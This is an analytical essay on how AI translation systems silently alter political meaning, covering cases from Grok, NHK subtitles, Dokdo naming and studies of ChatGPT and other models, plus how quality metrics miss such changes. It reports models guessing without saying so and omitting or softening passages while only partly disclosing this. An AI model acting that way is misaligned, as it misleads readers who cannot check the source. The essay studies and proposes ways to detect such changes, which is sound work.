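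The most likely explanation is that Grok, whose Dhivehi is poor, couldn't read the message and substituted what it had most often seen written about the two countries. If so, it was guessing recklessly without saying so, but it wasn't editorializing, because no preference about the content shaped the output. Grok could have reported that it couldn't translate the post, and X could have declined to offer translations from a language its model handles so badly.

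Several tests could show whether this is right, ideally on the version of Grok that X was using in January:

- **Ordinary Dhivehi texts.** If Grok also invents content when it translates recipes or weather reports, it lacks the skill, whatever else is going on.
- **The same greeting with other countries.** A tester could replace India with Japan or Sri Lanka. Protests against Japan would suggest a model that invents drama in general, while protests that appear only with India would point to association.
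- **The same greeting in Hindi or French.** Grok translates these languages well. If "anti-India campaigns" turned up there too, ignorance of Dhivehi could no longer be the excuse, and a political preference would become much more plausible.
- **X's own records.** These would show what Grok received besides the post. If the input included angry replies from other users, the campaigns may have come from them, and Grok would have mixed other people's words into Modi's message.

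Anyone with help from a Dhivehi speaker could run the first three on current versions of Grok, but a good result now wouldn't settle what happened in January. Only the companies can supply the records.

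## Political word choice and unstated guesses

Unlike Grok's version of Modi's greeting, a reframed translation may keep the reported facts and change only the standpoint. Suppose a Spanish newspaper prints *El ejército tomó la ciudad*, or "The army took the city." "The army liberated the city" describes the event as the army would, and "The army overran the city" describes it more as the defenders would. Checking who controlled the city afterward would not reveal either change, because the army controls it in all three versions.

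Labels for people and names for places can have the same effect as verbs. Place names are the hardest to judge because a translator usually has to pick one, and sometimes every available name favours one side or another.

### Terrorists, militants and martyrs

Suppose an Israeli army spokesman announces in Hebrew that soldiers have killed two *mechablim*, the ordinary Hebrew word for terrorists. If the English translation uses "militants", readers will think the spokesman chose a cautious word. "Terrorist" accuses someone of a particular kind of violence, usually against civilians, while "militant" only means that someone fights for a cause. Translating *mechablim* as "militants" therefore softens the accusation as well as changing the point of view.

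Many news organisations avoid "terrorist" in their own reporting, and a translator who works for one may have to follow its house style. But that style governs its reporters' words, not the spokesman's. Conversely, if a Hebrew journalist wrote *chamushim* ("armed men"), translating it into English as "terrorists" would add an accusation the journalist had avoided.

Readers often want to know which label a writer chose for a person or government. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of state media articles, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare Russian and Ukrainian coverage of Crimea without telling it which country each article came from. In the English-language articles, Russian outlets gave Sergey Aksyonov, who runs the peninsula for Russia, his official title, while Ukrainian outlets called him the head of a "puppet government". If someone translated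 the Ukrainian articles into French and used his official title instead, French readers would still learn who he was and what he decided, but not that the writers considered his government illegitimate.

"Terrorists" means the same thing as *mechablim*, but some labels have no good equivalent. An article in the language-industry magazine MultiLingual notes that Arabic newspapers write of "hundreds of martyrs" (*shuhadāʾ*) where English versions often have "hundreds killed", and says the English makes the dead anonymous. That is a real loss, but "martyrs" could mislead. Arabic speakers commonly use the word for civilians who died in a bombardment, whereas many English readers would picture people who chose to die for a cause. A translator could defend either "killed", which loses the honour, or "martyrs", which may add militancy.

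### The Senkaku Islands in NHK's subtitles

On 10 February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported in English on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) explains that software made English subtitles from the audio, and Google's AI translated those for online viewers. Some of the Chinese subtitles used the islands' Chinese name, Diaoyu.

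NHK ended the subtitles in all nine languages that day, after offering them for five years. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said the translations had proved unstable and that this was "not an appropriate service for NHK". According to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), an employee had noticed the phrases "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands."

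Those phrases are a good defence of the translation. Chinese speakers call the islands Diaoyu, much as English speakers call Deutschland "Germany", and translators normally use the names their readers know. The subtitles also kept what NHK had reported. A sentence that places the islands in a Japanese prefecture contradicts the Chinese government's position, whichever name it uses.

Unlike the Chinese name for Germany, the name Diaoyu is associated with China's claim to disputed islands, and the subtitles presented it as NHK's own wording. The subtitles could have used the Japanese name, which can also be written in Chinese, as 尖阁诸岛 (*Jiāngé zhūdǎo*). An NHK editor would have good reason to insist on that version, even if some viewers found it strange or provocative.

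NHK also had a recent reason to be nervous. The Japan Times (2024) reported that a newscaster on its Chinese-language news had called the islands Chinese territory on air in August, six months before the subtitles appeared. Inaba apologised to the governing party, and the newscaster lost his contract. Only the newscaster took China's side on sovereignty, but the two incidents may have looked alike to a Japanese politician.

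NHK was entitled to its own terminology, and any client can give a translator a list of required names. Without such a list, a system that writes "Diaoyu" for Chinese readers is following an ordinary convention, and those readers' expectations probably justify the change. If NHK had supplied a list and the system ignored it, that would be an error. In either case, the system would be editorializing only if it also favoured China where no convention could explain it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 934* classifies the case as unintentional, which seems right.

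The convention fails when a text is about the name itself. A Chinese translation of "Japan calls these islands the Senkakus" becomes false if it replaces "the Senkakus" with the Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands. Replacing the name in a quotation would also misrepresent a Japanese minister who used it to make a point.

### Dokdo, Takeshima and Liancourt Rocks

South Korea controls a pair of islets that it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. In April 2026 Seo Kyungduk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University in Seoul, complained that Google Translate translated "Dokdo" into Japanese as "Takeshima" (竹島). As reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?*, Seo called this "clearly a mistake" and pointed to a Netflix variety show whose Japanese subtitles spelled the Korean name phonetically, as ドクト.

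The Netflix example shows that the Korean name can be used in Japanese, but not that the Japanese name is wrong. Someone who types only "Dokdo" into Google Translate gives it no information about the speaker, the audience or any argument about sovereignty. The system can only offer Takeshima, which is what Japanese readers usually call the place. A phonetic spelling of the Korean name might leave some of them unsure which islets the writer meant.

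The complaint is much stronger for a political text. In August 2026, after Japan repeated its claim to Dokdo in a defence white paper, the South Korean foreign ministry protested that the islets were clearly South Korean territory. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat calls the same islets Takeshima and describes them as "indisputably an inherent part of the territory of Japan". If a Japanese translation of the Korean protest used only "Takeshima", readers would still learn that South Korea claimed the islets, but the ministry would appear to have used a name it rejects.

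Xinhua's *S. Korea protests Japan's continued territorial claims to disputed islets* (2026) gave both names for the islets in its first sentence and attributed each to the country that uses it. But the Chinese news agency wrote only "Dokdo" when it later described South Korea's control of the islets in its own words. Giving both names once doesn't settle which one to use in the rest of the article.

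A third name hasn't settled the argument either. In 2012 Google replaced "Dokdo" on its English-language maps with "Liancourt Rocks", after a French whaling ship nearly wrecked there in 1849. The South China Morning Post's *Google drawn into S Korea-Japan island dispute* reported that South Korea protested, although the Korean map still had "Dokdo" and the Japanese one had "Takeshima". Seo later collected reports from people in 42 other countries, all of whom saw "Liancourt Rocks", and The Asia Business Daily's *Google Labels Dokdo as "Liancourt Rocks" in 42 Countries* calls all of those labels incorrect.

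Seo also complains that Google Translate renders kimchi as *paocai* in Chinese. This complaint is partly about accuracy, because Seo says the two are completely different foods. If so, *paocai* names the wrong food, whereas "Takeshima" at least refers to the right islets. South Korea's government has specified *xinqi* (辛奇) as the Chinese word since 2021, but Chinese readers may not recognise it.

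These disputes also show that it is hard to infer motive from an output. In October 2025, Seo found that an AI search feature from Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, listed Dokdo as part of Japan. According to Financial News' *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?* (2025), the answer cited Japan's foreign ministry. A Korean company had no obvious reason to promote Japan's claim, so most likely someone searched for "Japanese territory" and the system repeated a Japanese source.

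### "Judea and Samaria" in Hebrew and English

The choice between names is easier to study when each name has an equivalent in both languages. Israel's government calls the West Bank, apart from East Jerusalem, "Judea and Samaria", a biblical name that implies a historical Jewish claim. Hebrew also has a literal equivalent of "West Bank", and English speakers can say "Judea and Samaria", so a translator working in either direction can keep the author's choice of name.

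Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation of Controversial Texts*, examined how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translated politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. They compared the translations with the source texts and looked at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 moderated texts in a left-leaning direction when it translated from Hebrew into English, and showed a right-leaning bias when it translated from English into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini kept closer to the source.

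ChatGPT-4 more likely followed the usual vocabulary of each target language than a single political preference, which can't easily explain why it leaned left when translating in one direction and right in the other. English-language news organisations tend to write "militant" and "West Bank", while "terrorist" and "Judea and Samaria" are more common in Hebrew. Levit and colleagues also discuss the difficulty of translating into Hebrew, for which models have much less text to learn from. A model with weak Hebrew might rely on common phrases.

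If this is right, ChatGPT-4 did roughly what Google's system did with "Diaoyu", but its changes are harder to justify. Claude and Gemini stayed closer to the source in the same two languages, so the languages didn't force the changes. Readers' expectations don't justify them either. An English reader who wants to know what an Israeli columnist wrote would want to see "Judea and Samaria", because the name reveals the columnist's politics, even though that reader may expect a newspaper to write "West Bank".

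Changes that reverse with the direction of translation are also hard to catch by translating a text back. Suppose a model turns "a militant from the West Bank" into the Hebrew for "a terrorist from Judea and Samaria". If it softens the wording as usual when translating back into English, the result may again be "a militant from the West Bank". An English-speaking editor comparing the two English versions would find nothing wrong, although Hebrew readers would get a very different description.

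Human translators have made similar changes. In *The ideological manipulation of Hebrew literature in English translation*, Asscher found that translations of Hebrew literary works published in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s toned down historically and ethically charged material for a largely Jewish readership. In *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation of Argumentative Political Newspaper Articles*, Bánhegyi (2025) found that translators of political writing mainly try to satisfy clients and reproduce bias uncritically, which Bánhegyi thinks reflects badly on the profession. That criticism applies to translators who adopt a client's slant, but carrying over the author's slant is part of translating faithfully.

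All three models in the Hebrew study are now several generations old, and newer evidence is more reassuring. In *ETHICA-MT*, Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a six-language test from situations where principles of translation ethics conflict, such as when faithfulness to the text clashes with another duty. They found that current models mostly default to representing the source faithfully. But the test covers much more than politics, and they caution that both people and software have trouble judging a model's ethical stance. A model can also be faithful in general and still favor particular words.

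### One Ukrainian statement in two languages

The language of the request can matter even when the text stays the same. In May 2019, shortly after Volodymyr Zelensky became president of Ukraine, dozens of civil society groups published a statement listing "red lines" for him, such as not holding separate negotiations with Russia. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a link to the English version and had one conversation about it in Russian and one in Ukrainian. In each, Smirnov asked the model to translate the statement, then analyse its political meaning, then describe who had signed it and whose interests they represented.

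The analyses differed sharply. In Russian, the model called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" and called their statement a "manifesto of limited sovereignty" for an elected government. In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and described the statement as a classic example of restraint on power from below. The basic facts were the same in both, including Zelensky's 73% of the vote and the absence of trade unions among the signatories.

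The contrast is only partial, because the Ukrainian analysis also contained criticism, saying that the signatories did not represent the whole people and used the language of an ultimatum. Smirnov thinks the most likely cause of the contrast is the training data, because Russian state media and their allies write much of the Russian-language material about Ukrainian campaign groups, and that material is hostile. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), which examines open-weight models in Russian, Ukrainian and English, likewise expects the training text in these languages to give different accounts of history and politics.

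A model asked to analyze a text is free to interpret it, unlike a model asked to translate it. Smirnov compared only the analyses but printed both translations in full, and readers can check them against the English original, published by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. The two right-hand columns of the table give the translations in English.

| English original | Translation into Russian | Translation into Ukrainian |
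|---|---|---|
| "the Russian information war" | "the Russian information war" | "Russian information aggression" |
| "a complete lack of understanding" of the threats | "a complete lack of understanding" | "a lack of understanding", after "in our opinion" |
| The consequences "could be devastating" | They "may be devastating" | There "may" be "negative consequences" |
| Crossing the lines "will inevitably lead to political instability" | Instability is "possible" | Crossing them "may lead to" it |
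| No separate talks with Russia, the occupation authorities or "their armed groups and gangs" | No separate talks with Russia and "its occupation structures" | No separate talks with Russia |
| Sanctions against "the aggressor state" | Sanctions against "the aggressor state" | Sanctions against "the RF" (the Russian Federation) |

The Russian translation kept more of the wording hostile to Russia than the Ukrainian one did, although it should have been easier on Russia if the slant of the analyses had carried over. The Ukrainian translation strengthened one phrase and kept the word "aggressor" elsewhere, but it was milder overall. Both translations changed an inevitable crisis into a possible one. They also left out a warning against a coalition with politicians from two parties, and the closing passage, which says that a president who crossed the lines would not be seeking real democratic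 change.

In each reply, the model partly disclosed these omissions by describing its output as a translation of the main text or content and offering a fuller one. A careful reader would know that something was missing, but would have no reason to suspect that "inevitably" had become "possible".

With one conversation in each language, chance could explain any of these differences. The Ukrainian translation was also shorter, so condensing may explain some of its mildness. Smirnov acknowledges that the study covers one document and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. Still, the two translations suggest that a model that takes a side when commenting on a text may not take the same side when translating it.

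### Recipes in the language of the enemy

When the Ukrainian translation replaced "the aggressor state" with "the RF", it dropped an accusation but identified the right country, since the statement was plainly about Russia. A model has much less evidence of which country is meant if someone asks it to translate a soup recipe "into the language of the aggressor".

In *We're Cooked!* (September 2026), Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov gave eight models requests of this kind. The requests, written in English and 16 other languages, asked for a translation of an English recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming that language. Some recipes were for national dishes, such as borscht for Ukraine and bibimbap for Korea. Others were for pancakes, which Gorovaia and colleagues treated as having no nationality.

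The researchers sent each of 196 different requests to every model ten times, for a total of 15,680 responses. They used a setting that removes nearly all randomness from a model's choice of words, so the ten repeats were probably very similar, and the evidence is closer to 1,568 separate observations.

The best response was probably to ask which language the user meant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often. Outright refusals were rare, with DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude refusing most. Otherwise, the models tended to choose a language themselves. One way to see the difference is to count the distinct pairings of a request language with an output language, such as a Ukrainian request that led to a Russian recipe:

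| Model | Distinct pairings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 41 |
| GLM-5 | 42 |

The eighth model, Mistral Large, also produced relatively few. The split doesn't follow nationality very well, since Google's Gemini behaved like the Chinese models. When GPT-5 did choose a language, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to the other American models'.

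The study's abstract says that Chinese models resolved the conflicts silently, but its detailed results support this only for Qwen, which explained its choices least. The Chinese models Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5 were among those that explained their choices most, along with Mistral, and they usually mentioned war, occupation or colonisation. GPT-5 and Claude gave mostly vague reasons. A model that writes "I have used Russian because Russia invaded Ukraine" has made a political judgment, but the user can see and correct it. Qwen's users mostly had to infer such judgments from the language of the response.

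Gorovaia and colleagues report that Russian was the most common choice other than English for almost every combination of model and framing word, but they give no overall percentage. All eight models produced Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani. They also produced Arabic for requests in Hebrew, Spanish for Portuguese and Lao for Thai.

Part of Russian's lead comes from the selection of countries. Four of the 16 are former Soviet republics other than Russia, and several share a border with Russia, which makes Russian a sensible answer for "neighbour" and a politically charged one for "aggressor". But the selection can't explain why Mistral sometimes chose Russian when a request in Spanish or Portuguese mentioned the "aggressor", because the study used those languages to represent Costa Rica and Brazil, neither of which Russia has invaded. Mistral seems to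 have answered with the aggressor that appeared most often in its training data, much as Grok seems to have filled Modi's greeting with familiar news. The models' most common choice also made up a larger share of answers for pancakes than for national dishes, as one would expect if they relied on a default when they had fewer clues.

English output is harder to interpret. If someone writes in Irish and asks for a recipe in the language of the coloniser, English is a reasonable answer, but the recipe is already in English. A model that returns it unchanged may have made a historical judgment or may have done nothing. The researchers acknowledge that English output may only reflect how much English was in the models' training data.

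Other limits affect the whole experiment. The researchers used GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, to sort the responses into categories, and it may miss the same things as the models whose responses it sorted. An AI model also translated the requests into about ten of the languages, and the researchers couldn't fully check how natural the translations sounded. They report patterns without inferential statistics, so differences between models could be due to chance. They also warn against inferring intent, since a model can pick Russian because of its training data or safety training without holding any view about Russia. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about a year old when the study appeared, so their successors may behave differently.

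Political texts often refer to a person or country without naming it. Suppose an Armenian newspaper reports that "the enemy" shelled a village, and the English version says that Azerbaijan shelled it. The guess may well be correct, but English readers will think the newspaper named Azerbaijan, and they won't see that it called the other side an enemy. Unlike with the missing Korean subject, the translator didn't have to guess, because "the enemy" works in English too.

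## What translation quality scores catch and miss

A company that translates millions of sentences a day can't have a bilingual person check each one for changes such as "the enemy" becoming "Azerbaijan". It relies on quality metrics, which score translations automatically, and on human ratings of a much smaller sample. Researchers developed both mainly to compare the overall quality of translation systems. A silent change often affects one word in a sentence that is otherwise accurate and fluent, so it may barely lower the score.

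### One verb in a sentence of 25 words

Suppose a French newspaper prints this invented sentence: *Deux semaines avant l'élection, la ministre a enterré le rapport de ses propres ingénieurs, selon lequel le barrage en amont de la ville risquait de ne pas survivre à un autre hiver rigoureux.* A faithful English translation has 25 words:

> Two weeks before the election, the minister buried her own engineers' report warning that the dam above the town might not survive another hard winter.

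A model that writes "filed" instead of "buried" changes only one word in a 25-word sentence, but it turns a minister who hid a warning from the voters into one who put it on record.

BLEU, an old metric that researchers still use as a baseline, counts the words and short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. With the faithful version as the reference, and ignoring punctuation, the "filed" version shares 24 of its 25 words, 22 of its 24 pairs, 20 of its 23 runs of three and 18 of its 22 runs of four. BLEU combines these fractions into a geometric mean:

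(24/25 × 22/24 × 20/23 × 18/22)^(1/4) ≈ 0.89

Another translator might write, "A fortnight before polling day, the minister suppressed a warning from her own engineers that the dam upstream of the town might not withstand another harsh winter." This keeps the accusation, but it shares just 16 of its 27 words with the reference translation, along with 8 of 26 word pairs, 4 of 25 three-word sequences and 1 of 24 four-word sequences, which gives it a BLEU score of about 0.19. The version that clears the minister scores much higher than this accurate one.

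Newer metrics should score the second translator much higher than older ones do, because they compare meanings as well as words, but they might not penalize "filed".

### What human annotators mark

The most detailed human ratings use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator compares the translation with the source, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. The accuracy categories include addition, omission and mistranslation, and other categories cover things like grammar and style. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) says that a minor error generally deducts one point and a major error five. WMT is an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them.

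"Filed" is a mistranslation. An annotator who notices how it changes what is said about the minister would deduct five points, but one who takes it for a loose synonym would deduct only one, the same as for an awkward preposition. MQM also has no category for softening and no field for whom an error favours, so ten softened attacks on one party would lower the score as much as ten spread across every party.

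In 2025 WMT used MQM for only two of its 16 language pairs. For the other 14, it used error span annotation (ESA), in which annotators marked errors without categories and then moved a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). ESA is simpler, but unlike MQM, it doesn't separate mistranslations from errors of grammar or style. Annotators also saw only the half of the inputs that the competing systems had translated most differently. This selection makes sense for ranking systems, but it would have made annotators less likely to see any insult that every system had softened in the same words.

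WMT (2026) switched to a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators judge several translations of a text together. That should help with the dam example, because "filed" looks much more suspicious next to "buried", though it would help less if all the systems wrote "filed".

WMT also added a task in which software must predict whether a segment is free of errors and can go out without a human check. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry they developed on older ratings. They counted a segment as error-free if it scored at least 85 and had no marked errors. If two annotators had rated the segment, their average score had to reach 85, but only one of them had to have marked no errors. A segment could therefore count as error-free even though one annotator had highlighted "filed". Annotators disagree often enough that a rule like this may be necessary, but a softened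 verb is the kind of error that one person notices and another misses.

### Learned metrics and quality estimation

COMET, the best-known learned metric, uses a neural network to convert the source, the translation and a reference translation into vectors, then combines these into a score. It was trained to predict the ratings people gave to translations in earlier WMT competitions. CometKiwi works similarly but needs no reference, an approach known as quality estimation. xCOMET, a later version of COMET, also tries to mark the errors in a translation.

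COMET can at least compare "filed" with "buried" when it has a faithful reference translation. Otherwise, it can catch the error only if it has learned that *enterrer un rapport* implies concealment. References can also be wrong. For 2026, WMT planned to produce its references by having people edit machine translations, or by generating and selecting them automatically. An editor who starts from a fluent sentence containing "filed" may well not change the word.

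*AskQE* (2025) tested how well reference-free metrics separate harmless changes from harmful ones. The researchers inserted one kind of change at a time into translations from English and reported the average scores. Higher scores are better on xCOMET-QE, and lower scores are better on MetricX-QE.

| Change | xCOMET-QE, Spanish | MetricX-QE, Spanish | xCOMET-QE, French | MetricX-QE, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
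| Harmless synonym | 0.882 | 3.325 | 0.845 | 3.682 |
| Addition that affects the meaning | 0.885 | 2.519 | 0.842 | 2.897 |
| Omission | 0.870 | 3.462 | 0.830 | 3.730 |
| Altered meaning | 0.712 | 6.510 | 0.573 | 6.718 |

Both metrics gave much worse scores when the meaning was plainly different. But MetricX-QE scored harmful additions better than harmless synonyms in both languages, and xCOMET-QE scored them very slightly better in Spanish. Omissions scored only slightly worse than synonyms. Changes to intensifiers (words like "very"), which *AskQE* classes as minor, averaged 0.908 on xCOMET-QE in Spanish, also better than synonyms.

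Softening a verb falls somewhere between using a synonym and changing the meaning. These averages suggest that a metric would catch "filed" in place of "buried" if it treated the two words as near opposites, but would miss it if it treated them as different ways of dealing with a report.

A company also can't simply reject every translation below a fixed score. On xCOMET-QE, Hindi translations with a spelling mistake averaged 0.630, while Spanish translations with an omission averaged 0.870. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics and also found that they score languages differently. So if the Hindi translation of a speech scores lower than the Spanish one, that doesn't show that the Hindi is less faithful.

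Some developers use quality estimation as a reward in training, and some use it to choose among several candidate translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings may favour systems that choose their output this way, and said that the human ranking would replace their automatic one.

### Tests for missing and invented content

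*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for these errors, contains translations in 18 directions, with omissions and invented content annotated by hand, both by sentence and by word. *OTTAWA* (2024) counts 2,865 examples in it, between 145 and 197 per direction, each with one of four labels from "no" to "full" for each type of error. When Dale and colleagues tested existing detection methods on all 18 directions, most conclusions that earlier researchers had drawn from a single language pair no longer held.

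HalOmi contains the output of dedicated translation systems, so it provides little evidence about the small, fluent changes that language models make. It also measures only whether content is missing or invented. Everything in the French has a counterpart in the dam sentence with "filed", so the omission label would probably be "no".

Checks in working products can be much cruder. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a deployed system that rejects a long translation for omission only if it keeps less than 70% of the source's paragraphs and is less than 15% of the source's length. If a model dropped four of ten equally long paragraphs, the system would accept the translation because it would still be above the length threshold. Yu intended the check for disastrous failures and acknowledges that it may miss subtle omissions.

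The 2026 conference gave the problem more attention. Its programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, included a preregistered audit of how differently metrics treat omissions and additions.

### Sentence similarity and back-translation

Sentence embeddings, the vectors that the program for finding cuts in Chinese editions compared, can also flag suspicious translations. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four language models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, and compared each result with three published human translations. They averaged the vectors of the human translations to find a centre, and then calculated:

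drift = distance of the model's translation from the centre ÷ average distance of the human translations from the centre

A drift of 1 means the model's translation is about as far from the centre as the human translations typically are. A panel of three AI models judged every translation with a drift above 1.5. Between 1.5 and 2.0, about 80% were acceptable variations and 7.9% contained a major error. Above 3.0, 51.6% contained a major error.

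High drift is therefore a good reason to look at a translation, but it doesn't prove an error. Metzger and colleagues caution that low drift is less reassuring than it seems. The "filed" version of the dam sentence, for instance, would probably have very low drift.

Back-translation translates a translation back into the source language and compares the result with the original. It can help people who are translating their own words into a language they don't know. It is less useful to someone who reads a French newspaper in translation because they don't know French, since they would again need a score to compare the two French texts. The second translation can also hide a change made by the first, as with the Hebrew terms for the West Bank. If *a enterré* ("buried") was translated as "filed", the second translation might be *a classé*, which can mean either filing a document or closing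 a case, and so looks closer to *a enterré* than "filed" does to "buried".

*Метрики культурно-семантической эквивалентности для больших языковых моделей* (2026), a study in a Russian journal, found that similarity scores can miss changes in translation. GPT-4o-mini translated 483 texts in Russian and 483 in Lingala, a language of central Africa, into English and back. The researchers measured how similar each text was to its back-translation. They also listed the 20 texts in the collection most similar to each original and the 20 most similar to its back-translation, then divided the number of texts on both lists by the number on at least one.

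| Language | Average similarity to the original | Average overlap of the two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.922 | 0.453 |
| Lingala | 0.329 | 0.075 |

An overlap of 0.453 means the two lists shared roughly 12 of their 20 texts. The Russian texts looked almost unchanged on the first measure, but their relations to other texts had shifted considerably. The researchers conclude that surface similarity understates distortion.

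That is plausible, but the second measure may overstate it. If many texts in a collection are about equally similar, a harmless change of wording can reorder the list. The study has no baseline, such as careful human paraphrases, to show how much reordering is normal. The Lingala result has a more basic problem, because the only back-translation printed as an example is in Spanish. If that happened often, the low scores mostly reflect output in the wrong language.

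A third approach is to ask questions about both texts. *AskQE* generates questions from the source, answers them once from the source and once from a back-translation of the output, and compares the answers. For the dam sentence, "Who wrote the report?" and "What did it warn about?" would get matching answers. Only a question about what the minister did with the report could expose the change, and the program would have to count filing a report and burying it as different answers. The advantage of this method is that a mismatch shows the reader what to check.

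How well a model performs on a translated text can also be a misleading test of the translation's quality. *The Devil is in the Details* (Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) studied machine translations of texts about political conflict in English, Arabic and Spanish. A language model specialised in conflict tended to perform better on the translations than on texts originally written in the same language. The translations had lost rare and specialised vocabulary, which made them easier to process. A researcher who judged the texts by that model's results would have preferred the translations despite this loss.

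### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade a translation. It can draw on much more knowledge than COMET, such as what it means for a politician to bury a report. At WMT in 2025, strong AI judges were best at ranking whole systems, but three older metrics that compare a translation with a reference did better on individual segments. One of them, chrF, only counts shared runs of characters. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and couldn't fully explain it. The weakness on segments matters because silent changes have to be found one segment at a time. Automatic raters of all kinds also struggled to locate errors and judge their severity, and some test sets showed that they could score fluent but irrelevant text too highly.

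It also matters whether the judge reports specific errors, because a reviewer can check a correction from "filed" to "buried" in seconds. Garland and Berger's prompt asks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a score without requiring it to name any error or justify the number, and sends up to 20 segments at a time. This keeps costs very low, but a reviewer who sees a score of 92 can't tell whether the judge detected "filed" and gave it little weight. *Remedy-R* instead has a model analyse accuracy, fluency and completeness step by step before it gives a score. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had small open models produce MQM annotations and corrections, along with scores that agreed well with human rankings of systems.

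A judge may also prefer gentle wording, as the translator does, and count "filed" as tactful. None of these evaluations tested for that shared preference, but metrics do have other biases. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that quality-estimation metrics were more likely to prefer the wrong grammatical gender when the source described a woman than when it described a man. Using a judge from a different developer may help, but that judge could have the same preference because developers post-train their models in similar ways.

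### Why refusals and notes lose points

Raters often give their lowest scores to outputs that depart from the source most openly. Vasileva and Sim began their search for overgenerations in WMT data with segments that people had scored between 0 and 10 out of 100. Most of the overgenerations they found were refusals, or explanations alongside a correct translation. They classed comments on translation choices as "technically incorrect outputs" and put them in the same category as text with almost no basis in the source. The answer about translating "1/3" into Japanese fell into this category, although it contained a correct translation. The "filed" sentence would probably have scored far higher.

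Vasileva and Sim started from the lowest scores, so their search can't show how often raters mark a translation down for including a comment. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou and colleagues (2024) had already catalogued refusals and commentary in models' translations, and argued that evaluations which ignore this behaviour are unfair to more verbose models. Claude 3.5, for example, declined to translate what it took to be song lyrics and offered a summary in German instead. In other cases, a model asked for more context before translating a fragment.

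Researchers have often discouraged such outputs. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of translation into Irish, dropped Copilot and Gemini after a pilot because they were verbose and often refused, and told the remaining ChatGPT models to respond "without any additional comments". The Russian and Lingala study also banned explanations in its prompt. These are reasonable ways to get clean data, but they leave a model no way to report that it was unsure of a word, so the experiments can't show whether a model would have disclosed a guess or hidden it.

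The argument for the penalty is that ordinary users want clean text. Someone translating a menu doesn't want a long note on the word for "stew", and a note in a subtitle file can break the subtitles. Many of the comments that raters penalised were also pointless. A refusal leaves the user with no translation, so it deserves a low score for usefulness.

All of that is an argument against putting notes inside the translation. An evaluator can meet it by having the model return the translation and any notes in separate fields, and scoring each on its own:

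| Output for the dam sentence | Score for the translation | Score for the notes |
|---|---|---|
| "Filed", with no note | Loses five points for a major error | Fails, because it hides a change |
| "Filed", with a note that the French accuses the minister of hiding the report | Loses the same five points | Passes |
| "Buried", with no note | Full marks | Passes, because there is nothing to disclose |
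| "Buried", with a note that the wording is softer than the French | Full marks | Fails, because the note is false |
| A refusal that gives the true reason | No marks | Passes |

The score for notes should also fall when a model adds pointless ones, or a model could score well by commenting on everything. Checking the notes as well as the translation takes more work, because someone has to decide which changes the model needed to disclose.

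Evaluators already have some of the tools they would need to credit models for reporting changes and guesses. WMT's 2026 programme includes TransClean, a benchmark for extracting clean translations from language model output. Extraction would stop a note from lowering the translation's score, but the model would still get no credit for the note if the evaluator then discarded it. In 2026, WMT also supplied instructions with each sample and counted failure to follow them as an error. If those instructions asked for a separate list of changes and guesses, a system that omitted the list would lose points.

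## Testing for a political lean in translations

If an Italian columnist writes *I ladri del partito di governo hanno svuotato le casse dell'ospedale* ("The thieves of the governing party emptied the hospital's coffers") and a model translates *ladri* as "officials" instead of "thieves", the mistake benefits the government. But one such mistake is very weak evidence that the model favours the government. A model that softened 2% of political attacks at random would soften about 200 in 10,000. If those attacks were split equally between two parties, about 100 of the mistakes would benefit each party, and supporters of either could find many examples that seem to show bias towards the other.

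A political lean is a difference in how often or how far translations change meaning, depending on which side the text favours or attacks. To find one, a tester has to compare translations of texts about both sides, and count the faithful translations as well as the unfaithful ones.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a model translates 1,000 posts about a tax. Readers label each post, and then its translation, as supporting the tax or not, and the label changes for 80 posts. If 40 gained support in translation and 40 lost it, the model is unreliable but its errors don't favor either side. If 65 gained support and 15 lost it, the error rate is the same, but anyone who reads only the translations will think the tax is more popular than it is.

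McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, tells these cases apart. It ignores the 920 posts whose label stayed the same and compares the two kinds of change, b and c:

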